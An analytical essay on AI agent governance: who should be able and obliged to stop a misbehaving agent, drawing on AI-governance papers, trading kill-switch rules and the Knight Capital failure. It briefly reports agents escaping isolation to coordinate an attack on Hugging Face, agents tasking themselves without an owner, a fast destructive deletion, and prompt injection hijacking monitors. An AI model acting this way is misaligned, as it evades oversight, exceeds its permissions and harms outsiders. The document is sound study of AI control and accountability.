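Only a few companies train the frontier models that thousands of businesses use to run their agents, so a regulator could realistically supervise every developer. A developer that hosts its own model can halt every agent that depends on it from one place. It also knows more than anyone else about how the model fails, and it can afford to keep staff on call overnight. If the duty should go to the company with the most power and expertise, it should go to the developer. SB 1047 and the AI Kill Switch Act largely follow this reasoning.

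*Deviant Machines* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the duty to prevent AI systems from misbehaving. It uses the criminological term "handler" for the party able to restrain the system. This is usually the developer, who so has the main responsibility in most cases. The deployer manages the place where the system acts, and shares responsibility for isolating the system and monitoring it in real time. The AI system has no such duty, because it controls none of the conditions that produced its conduct. Training a model to stop safely is therefore the developer's job.

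Expert opinion seems to point the same way, though the evidence is indirect. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 AI risks. The experts assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. But they were judging broad risks such as cyberattacks and false information, not who should halt a malfunctioning agent. The study defines responsibility by who can address a risk, who should, and whose failure to act lets the harm happen. Under that definition, Firm D is more responsible than Developer A for the false payments.

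The argument's premises are also only partly true. Developer A loses its single point of control once somebody else holds the weights. It has expertise in the model but knows little about furniture suppliers.

### The case for the deployer

Firm D knows what its agent is supposed to do and can stop it without interrupting anyone else's. The firm also chose to run the agent and profits from it, so it seems fair to make the firm control it. The AI Act follows this reasoning in requiring deployers to suspend high-risk systems. According to *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), regulators argue that responsibility should lie with the deployer, not the company that sells the model.

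*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offers a more abstract argument, the "downstream principle", under which whoever receives an output is responsible for accepting it and for what happens next. The model only recommends a payment. The software around it accepts the recommendation and activates the payment tool, so responsibility passes to the software. But the principle doesn't settle whether that responsibility falls on Firm B, which wrote the software, or Firm D, which runs it. Developer A also keeps some responsibility, because the principle requires the model's supplier to assess what the agent sends it.

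This argument relies on the weak premise that deployers can shut down their agents. Practitioners quoted in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* doubt that a large organisation can maintain human oversight of every agent, and fear agents "tasking themselves indefinitely" with no clear owner to switch them off. Some well-known agents also lack documented instructions for stopping them.

### The case for several holders

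Perez wants the law to require a working stop at each point where someone can halt an agent. He would add an emergency power to order a stop at the infrastructure level, which would cover cloud operators. His main premise is that control of an agent is divided, so a stop at one point may leave it running at another. He also treats failed stops as normal in complex systems, which is a reason to have more than one.

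In OpenAI's 2023 paper on governing agents, Shavit and colleagues also support overlapping controls, but they begin with the problem of blame. In their example of an unwanted plane ticket to Japan, every party can blame another. They add that the blame may even fall on a party that couldn't reasonably have prevented the harm. *Regulating AI Agents* calls this kind of fragmented responsibility the many-hands problem.

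Shavit and colleagues propose that society agree on baseline practices for each party before anything goes wrong. After an accident, investigators would look for the party that hadn't followed them. If the baseline required deployers to ask for approval before any large purchase, and the deployer in the plane ticket example hadn't done so, it would be easy to assign responsibility. The baseline could also vary with the setting. If an agent makes medical diagnoses, a doctor using it in a hospital might bear more responsibility than a patient using it at home, where more would fall on the company that built the app. The paper makes no strong recommendation on how to divide accountability overall.

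The paper is more specific about interruption. It calls the ability to turn an agent off crude but critical, and suggests requiring deployers to let users shut an agent down gracefully at any time. "Deployer" here means the company that builds and operates the agent. In the invoice example, that is mostly Firm B, and Firm D is the user. The user should be able to end the agent completely or halt one category of actions, for instance by revoking its financial credentials. The shutdown should also extend to every sub-agent.

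The agent would prepare a fallback before it starts, so that stopping it does not leave a job half-finished. For example, if somebody stopped an agent that had sent two of five invitations to a meeting, a script it had set up beforehand would tell the two guests that the meeting may not happen. Shavit and colleagues concede that such scripts get harder to write as tasks grow more complex, and that a good fallback might require a second agent. They also note that stopping an agent can do more harm than good, as when a faulty agent is helping in a life-threatening emergency.

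If the user can't or won't stop a harmful agent, the paper proposes that the deployer and the data centre operator should both be able to halt it as backups. Both might bear some responsibility for serious, continuing harm that they could have ended. They would need to know roughly what agents they were running, which threatens customers' privacy. Some stops might be automatic, like the circuit breakers that pause a stock market after a steep fall. The paper also suggests holding companies accountable for harm an agent does after they have lost control of it, so that they have a reason to build better controls.

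OpenAI's paper leaves model developers off that short list of parties who hold the off switch, though OpenAI is one itself. This doesn't exempt the company, because the paper treats it as a joint deployer when it also connects its model to tools. A developer that only supplies a model would have a smaller role.

### The case for the cheapest preventer

Economists of law often ask which party could have avoided an accident at the lowest cost. Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, called that party the "cheapest cost avoider" in 1970. If it has to pay for the accident, it will take any precaution that costs less than the expected harm, and nobody will waste money on more expensive ones. Shavit and colleagues, citing William Landes and Richard Posner's economic analysis of tort law, also want accountability to reduce harm "as efficiently as possible".

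Firm D can prevent the false payments at the lowest cost, since a clerk can telephone a supplier about a changed account number in five minutes. But if 10,000 deployers would each have to spend $1,000 guarding against a flaw in the model, and Developer A could fix it once for $2 million, the developer's fix would save $8 million. If an intruder has taken over Firm D's accounts, Cloud C may be able to stop the agent at the lowest cost.

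This flexibility is useful in court, where the judge already knows what went wrong. It is much less useful beforehand, because somebody has to install a switch before anyone knows what kind of fault will occur, and a company that expects a court to name someone else may install nothing. The test also assumes that a court can trace the cause. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) warns that when agents trigger one another's behaviour, responsibility spreads across owners, users and system designers in ways that are hard to untangle. The cheapest-preventer test is therefore better for dividing the costs of a failure than for deciding who must have a switch.

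### Who notices first

In the invoice example, Firm D has the best chance of noticing, because the money leaves its account. Neither the developer nor the deployer reliably notices first when an agent harms outsiders. OpenAI was both the developer and the deployer of the agents that breached Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Perez, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

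Researchers at Amazon, also outsiders, found the flaw that led to the withdrawal of Fable 5. A duty to stop agents does little good unless the company that holds it must also answer complaints. Having several duty-holders helps here, because a victim who can't identify the deployer may still be able to identify the cloud operator. The cheapest-preventer rule doesn't help a victim, because nobody yet knows which company to call.

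### Who can stop the least

Shutting down a single agent costs far less if the deployer stops it than if the developer withdraws the model. Suppose 10,000 deployers run agents on Developer A's model, and each loses $2,000 for every hour its agent is down. If Developer A withdraws the model, the deployers together lose $20 million an hour. If Firm D, one of those deployers, stops only its own agent, the loss is $2,000 an hour.

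Now suppose that Firm D's agent sends the fraudster four $3,200 payments an hour, $12,800 in total. Stopping that agent is worthwhile, but withdrawing the model would cost more than 1,500 times as much as it saved. Withdrawal makes financial sense only if at least about 1,563 of the 10,000 agents are losing money at the same rate, which would suggest that the fault is in the model.

| What stops | Cost per hour | Agents that must be losing $12,800 an hour to justify it |
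|---|---|---|
| Firm D's agent | $2,000 | 1 |
| Firm B's account, with 300 clients | $600,000 | 47 |
| The whole model | $20 million | 1,563 |

Unless Firm B has given each client a separate key, the narrowest stop Developer A can make is the one in the middle row, which costs 300 times as much as Firm D's. The calculation treats all deployers alike and counts only money, so it would be a poor guide if one of them were a hospital. It also gives the cost per hour, but a stop can last for weeks, as the Fable 5 shutdown did.

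A duty on developers should therefore cover narrow switches as well as a wide one.

### Who acts fastest and who prefers to wait

Any of these companies can disable a key or halt a program within seconds of deciding to, so most of the delay comes before the decision. Firm D can decide as soon as a clerk confirms that one account number is wrong, whereas Developer A has to find out whether the complaint is genuine and which requests are involved. For a flaw in the model, the developer is probably faster, because the alternative is to contact thousands of deployers and persuade each one to act.

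Some failures, such as the nine-second deletion by Cursor's agent, happen too fast for a person to intervene. Stopping them requires automatic limits in the harness or the tools, which the model developer rarely controls.

The companies also have different motives for delaying a shutdown. Suppose a sales agent earns its deployer $2,000 an hour but wastes $5,000 worth of other people's time an hour. The deployer is better off letting the agent run until someone makes the deployer pay for that lost time. A developer may hesitate because suspending the agent angers a paying customer and withdrawing a model is embarrassing. Charging the loss to the company that could have prevented it at the lowest cost would correct these motives, provided that company could predict it would be charged.

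When several companies can shut down an agent, each may wait for another to do it. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a railway station near Boston, where a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. For more than twenty minutes riders passed him without pressing the marked stop button, which anyone was free to use. An employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. The case shows that letting more people press a button isn't enough to ensure that someone does, although the riders had no legal duty to act, and companies with one might behave differently. A layered law should name the company that must act first, and require the others to act if that company refuses or can't be reached.

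### Who gains power over others

A duty to stop other companies' agents gives a developer a reason to read their traffic and an excuse to cut them off, and some of those companies may be its competitors. A deployer that can stop its own agent gains no power over anyone else. Shavit and colleagues ask what restrictions would keep companies from using shutdowns to police harmless uses, and they warn that monitoring could become a means of centralised control.

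Each additional company that can stop an agent increases the risk of a mistaken stop. If Firm B, Developer A and Cloud C each wrongly halted Firm D's agent once in five years, Firm D would face a mistaken stop every twenty months on average. That may be acceptable for a furniture maker but not for an ambulance service. The law can reduce the risk by limiting the outside companies' duty to defined cases, such as a request from the deployer or convincing evidence of serious harm to others.

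### When a backstop makes things worse

Two companies that look for faults should catch more of them than one. Suppose Firm D catches 90 per cent of faults and Developer A, working independently, catches 50 per cent. Together they miss 5 per cent (10 per cent times 50 per cent), so adding Developer A halves the share of faults missed.

Now suppose Firm D learns that Developer A is watching and cuts back on its own checks, so that it misses 40 per cent of faults. Developer A misses half of those, so 20 per cent get past both companies, twice as many as Firm D missed when it worked alone. The break-even point is a miss rate of 20 per cent for Firm D, because Developer A would miss half of those too, leaving the original 10 per cent. If Firm D misses more than 20 per cent, everyone would be safer without the backstop.

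These figures assume that the two companies catch faults independently, so Developer A is as likely to catch a fault that Firm D misses as one that Firm D notices. That is optimistic, because both companies may spot crude errors and overlook a good forgery. At the extreme, Developer A catches only faults that Firm D would have caught anyway, and the backstop adds nothing. The last column below assumes an intermediate case, in which Developer A catches a fifth of the faults that Firm D misses.

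| Faults the deployer catches | Both miss, if the developer catches half of the rest | Both miss, if the developer catches a fifth of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 8% |
| 80% | 10% | 16% |
| 70% | 15% | 24% |
| 60% | 20% | 32% |

In the last column, Firm D can slip only from 90 to 87.5 per cent before the arrangement becomes worse than having no backstop.

There are technical reasons to expect failures to overlap. Shavit and colleagues point out that a malicious instruction that hijacks an agent may also hijack the AI system that monitors it, since both read the same text. They also warn that fallbacks designed for occasional failures can be overwhelmed when many failures happen at once. A lender might keep a few employees to handle the 1 per cent of cases in which its loan chatbot fails, but they couldn't cope if every chatbot failed on the same morning. Developer A's complaints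 desk might be overwhelmed in the same way after a bad model update. The most useful second check works differently from the first. For example, phoning the supplier is a better check on a forged invoice than having a second AI model read it.

Nobody has measured how much less careful deployers of AI agents are when a developer is also watching, but a related problem exists in finance. FINRA's *Market Access*, guidance from the body that oversees American brokers, describes firms that relied on vendors' tools for their financial controls without understanding how the tools worked. Some weren't sure what their own limits were. This shows that such reliance happens, but not how often its harm outweighs the benefit of a second check.

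### How electronic trading assigns the switch

Financial regulators had to decide who must be able to stop a fast, autonomous program long before anyone built an agent on a language model. An investment fund that isn't a member of a stock exchange can trade there through a broker that is. The fund's algorithm decides what to buy and sends the order under the broker's identification code. Some brokers used to let these orders reach the exchange unchecked, an arrangement known as "naked" access.

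The US Securities and Exchange Commission banned this in 2010. Its *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) criticized some brokers for relying only on their customers' assurances that suitable controls were in place. It gave the example of a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, the algorithm enters 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

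Under the resulting Rule 15c3-5, a broker must automatically reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or that appear to be mistakes or duplicates. *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires these controls to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". The one exception, which resembles the cheapest-preventer argument, allows a broker to assign certain regulatory checks by written contract to a customer that is itself a registered broker and knows the final client better. The first broker remains responsible for those checks.

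The EU spreads the duty more widely. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires an investment firm that trades by algorithm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, which it calls "kill functionality". ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, explains in its answer *Kill functionality* (2017) that the firm may use several systems and procedures rather than a single one, as long as one decision can withdraw all the orders or any subset of them.

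A firm that gives clients electronic access to a market must have its own controls, "separate and distinct" from the clients', and must be able to stop a client's orders, according to the European Commission's text of the same regulation. This wording deals directly with the reliance problem, because neither company can count the other's checks as its own. The exchange has a third switch. European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires a trading venue to be able to cancel a member's orders in three circumstances:

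- the member asks, because it is technically unable to delete them itself
- the order book contains erroneous duplicates
- the venue's operator or a regulator has suspended someone

The exchange therefore has a defined emergency role and no general licence to second-guess its members. Cloud operators could have a similar one.

Several details in the European Commission's text would suit AI agents. Firms must be able to trace every order to the algorithm and the trader or client responsible for it, so that they can stop the right one. If a client resells its access, the provider must be able to tell the resulting streams of orders apart, but needn't know who is behind each. Firm B could allow this by giving each client a separate key, without telling Developer A the clients' names. After a set number of repeated trades, a strategy must switch off until a designated employee turns it back on.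 Monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds. Firms must also test whether staff with enough authority can reach one another outside trading hours. This kind of contact failed for Firm D at the weekend.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled roughly a tenth of American share trading, lost control of its own software about a year after Rule 15c3-5 came into force. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened.

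In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the eight servers of its order router, the program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight had moved the part of the code that signalled to the function that an order was complete, and never retested the function.

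When the market opened on 1 August, 212 customer orders activated the old function, and the server kept sending orders without registering that it had already filled the customers' orders. In about 45 minutes the router made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. Knight was left with unwanted net purchases of about $3.5 billion and net short sales (sales of borrowed shares) of about $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million closing these positions, or roughly $10 million for each minute the router ran.

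From 8:01 that morning, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before trading began at 9:30. Senior staff then saw a huge position building up in one account, but couldn't quickly tell where it came from. While engineers searched for the cause, the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempted repair, Knight removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated the old function on those too.

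The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally and no clear guidance on when staff should disconnect a faulty system. The account that held the unwanted positions had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't linked that limit to anything that could block an order. At that morning's average pace, the positions would have passed the limit in about a second. Knight's earlier reviews had mostly listed the controls it already had and confirmed that they worked. According to the SEC (2013), this was the first case brought under the rule, and Knight settled it without admitting or denying the findings and paid a $12 million penalty.

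Knight's failure weakens the case for leaving the duty with the deployer alone. Knight owned the software, could see the trades, needed no one's permission to disconnect and was rapidly losing its own money, yet it took 45 minutes to stop. The episode doesn't test the layered approach, because Knight both ran the algorithm and held the market access, so its orders didn't pass through a separate broker. A second firm with a working limit might have blocked them within seconds. Knight's chief executive had signed the annual certificate under the rule five months earlier, which also shows that a legal duty achieves little if nobody tests whether the company can perform it.

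### Where the comparison fails

A share order has a price, a quantity and a sender, so a simple program can compare it with a limit. Much of what agents do has no such numbers to check. For example, no threshold separates a fair rejection of a job applicant from an unfair one. Payments do have amounts, but each false invoice is for an ordinary amount and appears to come from a regular supplier. A cap on the total paid in a weekend would have limited Firm D's loss, but it would not have detected the fraud.

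Cancelling an unexecuted order is also fairly simple, because the trade doesn't happen. Even so, the EU requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market. Stopping an agent halfway through a task is more complicated, so a law that copied the trading rules would need much more detail about safe states.

Brokers and exchanges are licensed and relatively few, and all exchange trading goes through them. But anyone with a suitable computer can run an agent on downloaded weights without going through an intermediary that could block it, so the trading rules don't help in that case.

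Developer A's role also differs from the broker's. A broker passes the order to the market, whereas Developer A supplies the output that Firm B's program uses to make a payment request, and the bank carries out that request. In the trading rules, the closest counterpart to a model developer may be the company that sells trading software, and the EU regulation leaves the investment firm fully responsible for software it buys. The precedent therefore supports switches for the deployer and for whoever controls access to the tool more clearly than for the developer. A developer that hosts its model can cut off access to it, but that control is further from the harm.

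Finally, a broker is legally responsible for all trading under its identification code, even when a customer's algorithm sends the orders. A broker that neglects its controls may lose its own capital, whereas Developer A's contracts would shield it from most of Firm D's loss. A shutdown duty for developers would therefore need penalties large enough to give them the motive brokers already have to maintain their controls.
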